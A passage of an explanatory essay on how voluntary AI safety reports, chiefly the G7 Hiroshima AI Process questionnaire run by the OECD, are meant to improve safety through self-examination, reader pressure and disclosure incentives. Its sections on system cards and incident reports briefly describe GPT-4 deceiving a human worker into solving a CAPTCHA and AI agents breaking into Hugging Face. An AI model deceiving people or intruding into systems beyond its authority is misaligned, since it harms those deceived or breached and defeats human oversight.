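# Theories of change for voluntary public AI safety reporting

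## What the reports are and what they are meant to change

Voluntary public AI safety reporting means publishing information about one's own AI safety measures without being legally required to. A company that builds AI models might describe how it tests them, who in the firm can stop a release, or what happened when a system misbehaved. Governments have encouraged this reporting since 2023, mainly through the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that drafts common policy standards.

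Advocates expect such reports to make AI safer, but describing a safety test does not in itself change the test. A theory of change explains how people expect an activity to produce an outcome, by setting out the steps between them and the assumption behind each step. The usual account for AI reports has several steps, starting with a firm examining itself and ending with international standards.

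### Kinds of report

Some reports describe a whole organisation. In November 2025 Hitachi, the Japanese industrial group, published 18 pages of answers to a questionnaire on how it manages AI risk across the company. The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a G7 initiative. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes it as a bird's-eye view of an institution. Such a report can show who has authority over risk decisions and how a firm trains its staff, which a document about a single model usually leaves out.

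A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into levels by the harm they could help cause and set safeguards for each level. For example, a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon would need tighter security than one that could not.

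A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described how more than 50 outside experts had probed the model. It also described a test in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

An incident report is a published account of a case in which an AI system did harm, nearly did, or acted without authority. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limited voluntary investigations followed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that they produced concrete lessons but that their narrow scope left important questions open. Officials in California said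 the break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The public learned of this and similar cases from AI firms, breached companies, government testers and independent researchers.

Firms mix these documents. Bogen and colleagues found that some large model developers answered the Hiroshima questionnaire mainly by pointing to their own safety frameworks and system cards. The questionnaire is still the best place to study the theory of change, because it is the only scheme in which very different kinds of firms answer the same questions in public.

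### The Hiroshima reporting framework

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, while generative AI was spreading fast. It produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the G7's digital ministers endorsed the package containing the Code on 1 December 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, calls the package the first of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed.

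The Code lists 11 actions. Under the first, developers should test their systems throughout the systems' life for many dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and biased decisions about people. Other actions cover monitoring after release, security, and labels for AI-made content. Under Action 3, developers should publicly report what each significant new system can and cannot do. The stated reason is that this openness should increase accountability.

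Nobody had a way to tell whether firms were following the Code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7's ministers promised to monitor its application, and they turned to the OECD for a method. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with the G7 governments and outside experts. The OECD's task force had 17 members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French safety group SaferAI (OECD, *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). Twenty organisations from ten countries filled in the draft as a trial between 9 July and 6 September 2024 (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024).

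The pilot form, OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), went through the Code action by action, using a mix of open questions, yes/no questions and tick-boxes. On testing, for instance, it offered a short list of options, including red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and independent external tests, then asked for details of each. It also asked how long the answers had taken to write.

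Most of the tick-boxes were gone when the OECD launched the final form on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation (8 questions)
- risk management and information security (8)
- transparency reporting (5)
- organisational governance and incident management (8)
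- content authentication, meaning ways to show that AI made something (2)
- research and investment in safety (4)
- human and global interests, such as education and public benefit (4)

Firms answered almost every question on the form in an open text box. Some questions covered several topics, such as one on a firm's risk metrics and their caveats, its channels for reporting flaws, and its rewards for people who report them. The form set no page limit, and a firm could write about one model, the whole company or a blend of the two. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read ran from 9 to 60 pages.

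To be eligible, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD's AI work), or has signed up to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. By Bogen and colleagues' count, this excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments have joined the Hiroshima process's own Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Within eligible countries, many kinds of organisation can file. A Korean preparatory school has done so, as has RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

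The OECD's published rules require filers to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff confirm that the filer is eligible, no question is blank and the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. In return, the OECD lists the organisation, with its logo, under a "HAIP Brand", which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

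Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* had reported in 2025 that filers of the first version wanted ready-made answer options and separate modules for different kinds of organisation, and the new form largely provides both. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, most of them with follow-ups. It first asks whether the filer develops models, develops applications that use models, or puts AI applications to use. Each question is then labelled with the roles it suits. The one on sources of training data, for example, is for model developers.

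The new form also brings back tick-boxes, now alongside free text. The 2025 form asked what practices a firm uses to identify and evaluate risks, while the new one lists more than a dozen, from internal red teaming to automated monitoring. A firm that ticks independent red teaming also has to say whether a national AI safety institute took part. An open question then asks who decides to deploy a system and on what evidence.

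In a new question on agents, firms also state whether they build or deploy them and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent can use or human approval for sensitive actions. One of the options is "not currently implemented". The answers are still self-reported, but they are easy to add up. In OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from December 2026, 26 of 31 filers build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and connected systems around the model. Under the first version, a reader would have had to extract these numbers from prose, and a firm without controls could have left the subject out.

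### How many have filed

Published counts of the reports differ, mostly for reasons that the filing dates in the OECD's public register explain. Nineteen reports had appeared by the end of April 2025. A twentieth, from the Canadian firm TELUS Digital, followed on 28 May, and the OECD's September 2025 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analyses those 20. Four more, including Amazon's, appeared in October and November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues counted in late November. The Indian company Infosys filed on 29 December, bringing the year's total to 25.

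Two later OECD pages, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and *Inside AI risk management*, mistakenly say that the working paper analysed 25 reports. Its abstract says 20, and the last five of the 25 did not exist when the paper came out.

The figure usually given for 2026 is 31, the number of reports that organisations filed between June and September using version 2.0. According to the register, all of them went online on 2 October. Four more followed in November, bringing the register's total at the end of that month to 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from 2025 had filed again.

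Twenty-five reports in a year is not many for a scheme backed by the G7, and the French business magazine Alliancy called the result modest in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report on the new form by the time version 2.0 launched. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November, but the French model developer Mistral AI, which had also pledged, had not.

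The mix of filers has also changed. Japan and the United States supplied 16 of the 24 reports in the Brookings count, and France none. Ten of the 35 reports in 2026 are French, probably partly because of the launch in Paris under a French G7 presidency. Little can therefore be inferred from growth in the total about the companies that build the most powerful models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed in both years. Neither Meta, which helped to design the questionnaire, nor any organisation from China appears in the register.

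### The chain from report to safety

The OECD says the framework is meant to make risk measures transparent and comparable and to help good practices spread. These aims leave open how publishing a report would change what an engineer does the following month.

Bogen and colleagues set out the missing steps in January 2026. On their account, public reporting encourages firms to examine themselves and lets them compare their practices with those of their peers, which gradually improves internal processes and opens a path towards shared international standards. They found that the framework had a theory of change linking reporting to safe AI, but they considered it underdeveloped and recommended spelling it out. They thought the reports were part of the difficulty, because firms filed for different reasons and wrote about different things, so an observer could hardly connect reporting to results.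 They suggested that firms state how their governance had changed over time and separate the measures already in place from those still planned.

Version 2.0 took up only a little of this. It has no question about what a firm has changed since its last report. OECD staff wrote in *Inside AI risk management* that publication should build trust, support peer learning and promote international consistency, again without explaining how.

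A theory of change is useful because people can test it piece by piece. The method comes from the evaluation of social programmes, where the American researcher Carol Weiss argued in the 1990s that evaluators should write down the assumptions behind a programme and check each one. At every link an evaluator asks what has to be true, what one would observe if it were, and what would have happened anyway. For the Hiroshima framework the questions look roughly like this:

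| Link | Assumption | What one would see if it held | What might have happened without the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting leads to self-examination | Writing the answers forces staff to find out things the firm did not know about itself | Drafters discover gaps, or two teams with conflicting rules | An audit or a customer's questionnaire turns up the same gaps |
| Publication leads to comparison with peers | Firms answer the same question in the same way, and someone reads the answers | Staff can name a practice they first met in a rival's report | Firms learn it from research papers or from people who change jobs |
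| Learning leads to better processes | Managers act on what they learn, and daily practice follows the written policy | Testing, staffing or release decisions change after the report, and outsiders can confirm it | A law, an accident or a big contract forces the change |
| Better processes lead to shared standards | Good practices spread, and standard-setters pick them up | Later reports use the same terms and limits, and standards bodies draw on them | Standards bodies reach the same text on their own |

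The last column is the hard one. Suppose a firm reports in 2026 that it now hires outside red teams, which it did not do in 2025. The questionnaire may have prompted the change, or a bank may have demanded it before signing a contract, and the report would read the same in both cases.

Comparing a firm's reports over time gives only limited evidence of whether reporting changes its practices. Sixteen firms have now filed twice, but the questions changed between filings, so a newly reported practice may be an old one that the earlier form didn't ask about. Comparing filers with firms that never filed is also unreliable, because companies choose whether to report and those with good processes have more reason to do so. Better governance among filers could therefore be a cause of reporting rather than an effect. A government could avoid this selection problem by inviting a random half of its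 eligible firms to file and tracking both halves, but none appears to have tried.

The links also depend on one another to different degrees. Self-examination could improve a firm even if nobody read its report, in which case a confidential questionnaire might work nearly as well as a public one. Peer comparison requires published reports, readers and comparable answers, and shared standards require all of that and more. If each of the four links had a hypothetical 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance of holding, so someone can be optimistic about every step and still doubt the final result.

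### Accountability

The Code and the OECD also promise accountability, which involves more than openness. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

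If a hospital must give its infection figures to a health inspectorate, the inspectors can ask why one ward does worse than the rest, conclude that the hospital neglected hygiene, and fine it or close the ward. If the hospital only put the figures on its website, the public would have the information, but nobody in particular would be responsible for acting on it. Bovens also concludes that transparency is often a precondition of accountability but lacks a forum on its own.

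A Hiroshima report provides the explanation this definition requires, but little else. Firms file by choice, so they have no obligation to explain themselves. The OECD is the obvious candidate for the forum. It has some power to ask questions, since it may request further submissions and non-public supporting information, but it has no procedure for judging the answers. Customers can take their business elsewhere if they dislike what they read, but they have no right to a reply.

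The consequences are also weak. The OECD may remove a firm from its HAIP Brand page if the firm files late, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives false information, or acts inconsistently with its own report. The last ground comes closest to real accountability, but the rules don't assign anyone to check whether firms do what they reported. Late filing is easier to detect. At the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than 12 months without filing again, and their old reports were still in the public register.

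## The view that writing a report improves the firm that writes it

The missing forum matters less to people who think a Hiroshima report does much of its good while staff are still working out what to write, before anyone outside the company reads it. On this view, filling in the questionnaire makes a firm look at its own arrangements, and some turn out to be missing, out of date or contradictory.

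The people who run and promote the framework say that reporting helps the firms that do it. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several filers found "unexpected internal value" because the exercise clarified roles and got technical, legal and executive teams talking to each other. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, on its *Reporting Framework* page, calls the framework a mechanism for "internal capacity-building and coordination".

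Three Japanese academics, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, have developed this idea furthest. Their *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025) draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 filers and describes the questionnaire as "a catalyst for internal reflection". Their later *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (November 2025), a guide for firms that want to file, makes the bolder claim that reporting "reveals gaps between policy and practice".

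Companies emphasize different things. Salesforce, the American business software firm, mostly wants a shared language. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, which Paula Goldman of Salesforce wrote for the OECD's site in July 2026, presents a patchwork of national rules that define risk differently as the main threat. Japanese filers talk more about what they learned.

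### From question to commitment

Companies tend to document their work department by department, so a subject that belongs to no department can go undocumented for years. A questionnaire written outside the firm can raise such subjects. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers too much for any single department to answer alone. The Japanese ministry's June 2026 guide to joining the framework is addressed to executives, developers, and staff in legal, risk, security, quality and internal audit. The OECD has supplied a blank Word version of the questionnaire for companies to circulate internally.

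Ema and colleagues recommend that a coordinator collect the answers. This person gathers existing documents, decides whether the report covers a model, a service or the whole company, holds meetings between departments and gets executives to approve the result. Their worksheet has space beside the questions for a deadline and the name of the person responsible. If the coordinator can't find anyone to name, the firm has probably discovered that nobody is responsible for that subject.

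Disagreements come out at this stage. The University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* records several filers' accounts of writing their reports, given at a Tokyo event in November 2025. Momoko Hosono of Fujitsu said that departments attached different importance to the same subjects and that she had to translate between them. At the online retailer Rakuten, teams had been working with AI separately. Writing the report gave them a common account of what the company was doing, and they noticed that many existing IT controls could be extended to AI. Naohiro Furukawa had handled AI governance alone at ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, since 2020. Working through the harder questions showed him things he had overlooked.

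The last step, publication, turns the answers into a dated statement that the firm has to renew every year. If the firm later drops a practice, it must either admit this in the next report or leave a false statement in public. Ema and colleagues advise firms to state each year what has improved. In November 2025 they also complained that an updated report replaced the old one on the OECD's site, which made backsliding easy to miss. The site now keeps the old reports too.

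### One question at an invented firm

Tarn Health is an invented company with 200 staff. It sells hospitals an assistant that uses another developer's language model to draft discharge letters, and it updates the assistant every two weeks. Its coordinator is working through OECD version 2.0, which has questions about who has authority to deploy a system, who is finally accountable for risk decisions, how staff learn the firm's policies (it gives confidential channels for concerns as an example) and how the firm follows up incidents. She condenses these into one question for five departments and emails it to them: who can stop a release, and how does a concern reach them?

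Engineering replies that the release manager can hold any update. The product team thinks only the head of product can, because hospital contracts set delivery dates. Legal sends a policy from 2023 that gives the decision to an AI risk committee. The committee last met 14 months ago and its chair has since left, so the written policy is the least accurate of Tarn's three answers.

The firm has more trouble with the second half of the question. In the spring, a nurse had reported a letter that left out a patient's dose of blood thinner. The support desk filed the complaint under "text quality" and closed it. The security team uses "incident" to mean a breach and the support desk uses it to mean an outage, so nobody treated the missing dose as one. None of the people who might have stopped the next release heard about it.

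Tarn could paste in the 2023 policy, but it has to attest that its answers are true, and the coordinator knows this one would be false. Supporters of the framework hope the managers will meet and settle the matter. Suppose they do, and they give the chief medical officer the power to hold any release, widen "incident" to include clinically wrong text, and tell the support desk to pass complaints about such text to her within a day. Nobody has arranged cover for her holidays, so on that point the firm writes "not yet implemented" and promises a solution by March. The handbook recommends this kind of wording for gaps.

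Eight months later the sales director wants to release an update before the quarter closes, and the medical officer refuses. Without the report, seniority might have settled the argument. Now the sales director has to ask colleagues to break a procedure that the company has published and that a hospital may have copied into a contract.

But Tarn could more easily have written that deployment decisions "undergo multi-level review with senior oversight". Every department could have agreed to that sentence without learning anything. The first version of the questionnaire made such answers easy to give, since it asked only how a firm had embedded risk management in its governance. Bogen and colleagues found that its questions on accountability revealed little about how firms assign responsibility. Version 2.0 asks which roles advise, which decide and which have final accountability, so a vague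 answer is at least easier to spot.

### Where the idea comes from

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation* is the classic account of a related approach. Under management-based regulation, a regulator requires a firm to study its own hazards and plan for them, rather than telling it which equipment to install or limiting its emissions. Food safety is a standard example. A meat processor must list the points on its production line where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, such as a cooking temperature, and record whether it stays within the limits.

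The reasoning is that firms know their own operations better than any inspector does. Coglianese and Lazer argued that having firms do their own planning suits industries in which firms differ widely and regulators can't easily measure the result. AI fits both conditions, since a Paris metro operator and Anthropic have little in common, and nobody has an easy way to measure how likely a model is to help someone cause a disaster. But in Coglianese and Lazer's account, the state requires the planning and has to be involved in how firms carry it out, because a company may gain little from precautions that mainly protect other people. The Hiroshima framework involves similar planning, but no inspector oversees it.

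David Hess, an American scholar of business ethics, applied similar reasoning to social reports, in which companies describe their effects on workers, communities and the environment. He drew on reflexive law, a theory associated with the German jurist Gunther Teubner, which holds that law can often achieve more by making organisations examine themselves than by dictating outcomes. In *The Three Pillars of Corporate Social Reporting as New Governance Regulation* (2008), Hess named the pillars as disclosure, dialogue and development. The firm publishes, the people it affects respond, and the firm changes how it makes decisions. Supporters of self-examination expect much of the development to come from preparing the disclosure. Hess's scheme only partly supports this view, because it also requires a response from the people affected.

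Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a company that fails to live up to what it publishes about corporate social responsibility (CSR) is not always hypocritical. Announcing an ideal it has not reached can raise what managers expect of each other, and it gives employees words to quote back at them. If critics punished every shortfall, companies would learn to promise only what they had already done.

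Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert described how this might happen in banking in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012). They studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary code from 2003 on the social and environmental risks of large projects that banks finance. A bank could sign for its reputation and change very little. But in their account, banks that kept talking about the code became trapped by their own statements, and a commitment that began as show could gradually become real.

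This is the view's best answer to the charge of decoupling, the lasting gap between published policy and actual practice that critics expect. It depends on somebody taking the published words seriously. The banks had campaign groups watching them, whereas Tarn Health would have its own medical officer and perhaps one attentive hospital. People also need to be able to tell promises from descriptions of current practice, because it is hard to hold a firm to a promise it appears to have already kept. According to Bogen and colleagues, most filers in the first Hiroshima round did not clearly separate the practices they had from those they were planning or piloting.

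### Why publish the answers?

Everything useful at Tarn, up to the argument with the sales director, happened before the company filed its report. Tarn could have asked itself the same question without publishing the answer. An internal document could also have been franker, including the nurse's complaint and the name of the manager who missed it. Bogen and colleagues distinguish internal documentation, which helps staff identify risks and choose remedies, from public disclosure, which typically contains less detail.

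Defenders reply that a firm left to itself tends to put the exercise off. Publication sets a deadline and makes someone responsible for meeting it. Outside readers won't know what "the committee" is or what the firm means by an incident, so the writers have to explain these terms. Executives are also likely to read a text more carefully when it will be published under the company's name. Bogen and colleagues suggest that even firms with well-developed processes may find the report a useful "forcing function" for reflection and coordination.

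This reply is only partly convincing, because a firm can get a deadline and a responsible author without publishing anything. A bank's questionnaire for its suppliers imposes both, as does a certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor can also ask follow-up questions. Publication adds a wider audience and makes it awkward for the firm to go back on what it has said. The framework is also cheap. According to the handbook, it requires no ISO-style audit, so a small company that can't afford one can still take part.

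Because the report will be public, a firm can also take the shortcut of writing it from material that is already public. Koichi Takagi, who coordinated the report of the telecoms company KDDI, replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had AI tools such as ChatGPT write first drafts from public sources in seconds. Staff then checked and revised the drafts, and KDDI still says that the exercise helped it to review its progress objectively. But such a draft contains what the firm already says about itself, so a gap between policy and practice will not appear in it unless someone looks for one during the revision. Some of the firms that Ema and colleagues interviewed had likewise mostly rearranged public information, while others had to gather new information internally.

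### Which firms should gain most

If the mechanism works as its supporters describe, a firm should gain in proportion to what it learns while writing. A company with few procedures has the most to learn. One with settled procedures should mainly get better coordination, and one that answers by linking to existing documents should get very little. Bogen and colleagues also think that reporting may push less mature firms to improve their risk management.

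Salesforce is a good example of a mature firm. In the OECD's *Building a responsible AI future*, it describes an ethics office that reviews products, a council of executives that speeds up decisions on AI, an advisory council with outside experts dating from 2018, and a board committee that meets the chief ethics officer every quarter. A company like that can answer much of the governance section by describing structures it already has. Microsoft also had existing documents to draw on, and in the handbook it reports stronger collaboration and a process it can reuse for later reports. SoftBank claims larger gains from participating, including better AI ethics training and refined rules for using generative AI.

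The developers of the most powerful models have the most documents to link to, so the view predicts the least change at the firms where change might matter most to anyone mainly worried about those models. Firms with few such documents may never file a report. The handbook divides AI governance into seven phases and tells companies preparing a report to assume that phase four or five is already in place. By then a firm has normally assessed its use of AI, set its aims and made someone responsible, which is much of what a first report might have prompted it to do.

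New subjects should be an exception. A company with long-established committees may still have no settled way to govern AI agents, and Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan said at the Tokyo event that putting such governance into practice still involved trial and error. An experienced firm should learn more from questions the OECD has just added than from those the firm has answered before.

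## The view that readers of reports put pressure on firms

A firm can examine its safety practices honestly, find a gap and decide that closing it costs too much. If the findings stay private, nobody outside can object. Proponents of this view think publication changes the firm's calculation because customers, investors and officials can reward firms that handle risk well and penalize those that don't. A manager asking for a safety budget then has a commercial argument for it.

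Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society organisations, argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that private reporting can't produce the accountability that public information makes possible. New laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have developers share information privately. The group also reviewed what 13 organisations publish and found that readers can now learn more than ever about how people use AI, but still can't tell how common serious incidents are.

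### The five audiences

Ema and colleagues interviewed filers of the first Hiroshima reports and found that the firms were writing for different audiences, which the researchers sorted into five groups. The middle column of the table gives the motives the researchers recorded, and the last column gives the obvious ways each audience could act on a report.

| Audience | What firms hoped to gain | What these readers could do |
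|---|---|---|
| International bodies, such as the OECD | Visibility, and a reputation for following global norms | Ask for more detail, or hold up one firm's practice as a model for others |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules | Question the firm, or make a practice a condition of public contracts |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clear contracts and agreement on who bears which risk | Refuse to buy, or copy an answer into a contract |
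| The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand | Switch products, sell shares or work elsewhere |
| The firm's own staff | A shared understanding of how the firm governs AI | Quote the report to managers who ignore it |

Business customers probably have the most influence per reader. There are few of them, they spend a lot, and they can ask questions before they sign a contract. Some filers wrote with them in mind, including technical detail for engineers and compliance officers. Members of the public are far more numerous, but each has little reason to read 60 pages about a company's risk management.

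The audiences also care about different risks. A hospital that buys Tarn Health's discharge letters suffers directly if a letter leaves out a dose, so it will press Tarn on clinical errors. A bank that buys a general-purpose model will worry about leaks of customer data, but it has no special reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that harm would fall on everybody. Pressure over risks of this kind has to come from officials, investors who fear lawsuits, or the developer's own employees.

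One person interviewed by Ema and colleagues thought that companies would respond strongly if shareholders and institutional investors came to value the Hiroshima framework. The researchers agreed, citing as a precedent the rise of investment funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance grounds, which had pushed firms to take social responsibility more seriously. They suggested presenting the framework at investor events. But investors can't put pressure on firms over a framework they haven't heard of, and in 2025 several filers said that even colleagues in their own firms did not understand why it mattered.

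### How a reader's decision reaches the firm

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the best-known account of how published information changes behaviour. It compares 18 disclosure policies, on subjects from car safety to toxic pollution, and describes an "action cycle".

Proponents of this view often cite restaurant hygiene grades. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display the grade from their latest inspection, from A to C, where customers can see it from the street. When customers see a C and go elsewhere, the owner notices the drop in sales, suspects the grade is the cause, and has the kitchen cleaned before the next inspection. Customers then respond to the new grade.

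This process can fail at any step. Information affects users only if it becomes part of a decision they already make, which Fung and colleagues call embedding. It must be useful, available when and where people make the decision, and understandable to them. A restaurant hygiene grade posted on the door meets all three conditions. The safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals meet them poorly. In one study, workers understood only about 60 per cent of the contents, and many of those who did understand could neither change jobs easily nor persuade a manager to use another chemical.

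The same conditions apply to the firm, whose managers have to care about what users do, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales when the real cause is that shoppers have started to read the sugar content.

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between Tarn and a competitor. Tarn's report says that the chief medical officer can hold any release, and the competitor's says that releases "undergo multi-level review". The hospital's purchasing officer asks the competitor who can stop an update, gets no clear answer and chooses Tarn. This gives the competitor a reason to give somebody the authority to stop releases only if the hospital explains its decision. Otherwise, the competitor's sales team may conclude that Tarn was cheaper, and its release process will stay as it is.

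Firms may also act before anyone reads their reports. Fung and colleagues note that managers who want to protect their market share or reputation try to predict how the public will react, and improve early. This possibility strengthens the view, since even a report with few readers could have led the firm to improve beforehand. It also makes the view harder to test, because the readers whose reaction the firm feared may never do anything that a researcher could observe.

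Some pressure is political, as with the data that American banks must publish on where and to whom they lend. Home buyers rarely look at the data, but community groups use it to challenge banks that neglect poor or minority neighbourhoods. Bank executives are most attentive when they want to merge with another bank, because they must then satisfy rules on lending to local communities. An AI developer bidding for a large government contract may be in a similar position, and one well-informed official who reads its report during the bidding could matter more than thousands of readers at other times.

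People can also respond badly to information. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels, switch to biscuits with less sugar and fat, and then eat so many more that they end up no healthier. Buyers of AI could make a similar mistake by favouring the supplier with the longest report.

The action cycle fits the Hiroshima framework imperfectly, because Fung and colleagues designed it for information that governments require firms to publish. In their diagram, they put information that firms volunteer under "without transparency", since companies have many reasons to leave out whatever would hurt them. Applying the cycle to voluntary reports therefore requires a separate explanation of why a firm would publish something unflattering.

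### Selection, change and reputation

Research on health care distinguishes two processes that the action cycle combines. In *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, Berwick, James and Coye (2003) called them selection, in which people use published results to choose better providers, and change, in which providers get better at delivering care.

Two hypothetical hospitals each treat 500 heart patients a year. At one, 2 per cent of the patients die, and at the other 4 per cent, for a total of 30 deaths. If 300 patients move from the worse hospital to the better one and the death rates stay the same, 24 people die. Selection has saved six lives without either hospital improving. If the worse hospital instead studies the better one's methods and matches its death rate, 20 people die and no patient has to move.

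The two routes can reinforce each other. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, links them through market share: a hospital that fears losing patients has more reason to find out where it is underperforming.

For AI, selection works best against harms that grow with the number of users, such as wrong drug doses in hospital discharge letters. It does little to stop people using AI to make biological weapons, because a developer with weak safeguards could lose nine tenths of its customers and still offer its model to a person who wants to misuse it. In such cases, selection helps only if the lost income makes the developer strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model.

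Change doesn't depend on customers, but unlike the self-examination at Tarn, it requires a comparison. A hospital learns that its 4 per cent death rate is bad by seeing the other hospital's 2 per cent. Some Hiroshima filers have read each other's reports, and they told Ema and colleagues that the level of detail varied widely. A security team could still learn from a rival's report that the rival hires outside red teams, but not which firm has the safer model, because the reports contain nothing like a death rate.

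Berwick and colleagues concluded that neither route worked reliably in health care. The people who could have chosen between providers often lacked the knowledge or motivation to use the data, and the providers often lacked the capacity to improve. Supporters of public reporting can point to a third route, reputation. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) argue in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that managers act to avoid public embarrassment even when no patients leave. They rely heavily on the work of Judith Hibbard, whose Wisconsin experiment found that hospitals made greater efforts to improve when their results went to the public than when only their managers saw them.

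Hibbard sets demanding conditions for such pressure. The results must rank the providers, reach a wide public, be easy to understand and be followed by later results, so that people can see who has improved. The Hiroshima framework clearly meets only the last condition, through its annual filing. A ranking might meet some of the others, but when Ema and colleagues showed filers a sample in June 2025, several objected strongly.

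### Why a firm might report unasked

In 1981, two economists published an answer to the problem of unflattering information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he may not lie.

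If a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box, a sensible buyer assumes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. The seller can foresee this, so he states the true number. Grossman thought the result obvious for competing sellers, since those with good products will want to stand out. He found it remarkable that the result also held for a monopolist, such as the only company selling a new kind of product.

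Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The salesman can always reveal all the facts, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. A rational buyer's opinions must also be correct on average, so they can't ever be too high either, and must match the truth every time.

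Economists call this process unravelling, because once the best firms report, the next best have a reason to report too, and so on down. Many real sellers stay silent, though, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, puts the question of why unravelling fails first on its list of theoretical problems. Two likely reasons are that reporting takes resources and that many people are inattentive. A small model with invented numbers shows how much each reason matters.

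In a simple model, every AI firm has a safety score from 0 to 100, and firms are spread evenly along the scale. Each firm knows its own score. Readers know only the spread, so they assume a score of 50 for a firm they know nothing about. Each point in readers' average estimate of a firm's score is worth one unit of money to the firm, through sales, cheaper finance or goodwill. Publishing a report reveals the firm's true score and costs it 10 units in staff time and legal risk.

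Suppose first that all readers pay attention and no firm has yet reported. A firm that scores above 60 gains by reporting, because it will get its score minus 10 rather than the 50 that readers assume. Once those firms have reported, the silent firms score between 0 and 60, and readers estimate them at 30. Now every firm above 40 gains by reporting. Once they report, the estimate for silent firms falls to 20, so firms above 30 report too. The cutoff keeps falling, through 25 and 22.5, and settles at 20. A firm that scores exactly 20 gets 10 whether it reports (20 − 10) or stays silent (the average score of the silent firms).

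Now let only a share *a* of the audience draw conclusions from reports and from silence, while the rest go on assuming 50 whatever happens. Call the cost *c* and the cutoff *t*. A firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

- if it reports, it gets *a·t* + (1 − *a*)·50 − *c*
- if it stays silent, it gets *a·t*/2 + (1 − *a*)·50, because attentive readers know that silent firms lie between 0 and *t* and average *t*/2

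The inattentive readers contribute the same amount to both lines and cancel out. That leaves *a·t*/2 = *c*, so ***t* = 2*c*/*a***. Firms above *t* report. With a cost of 10 the results are:

| Share of the audience that pays attention | Cutoff | Firms that report | Attentive readers' estimate of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| Half | 40 | 60% | 20 |
| One fifth | 100 | None | 50 |

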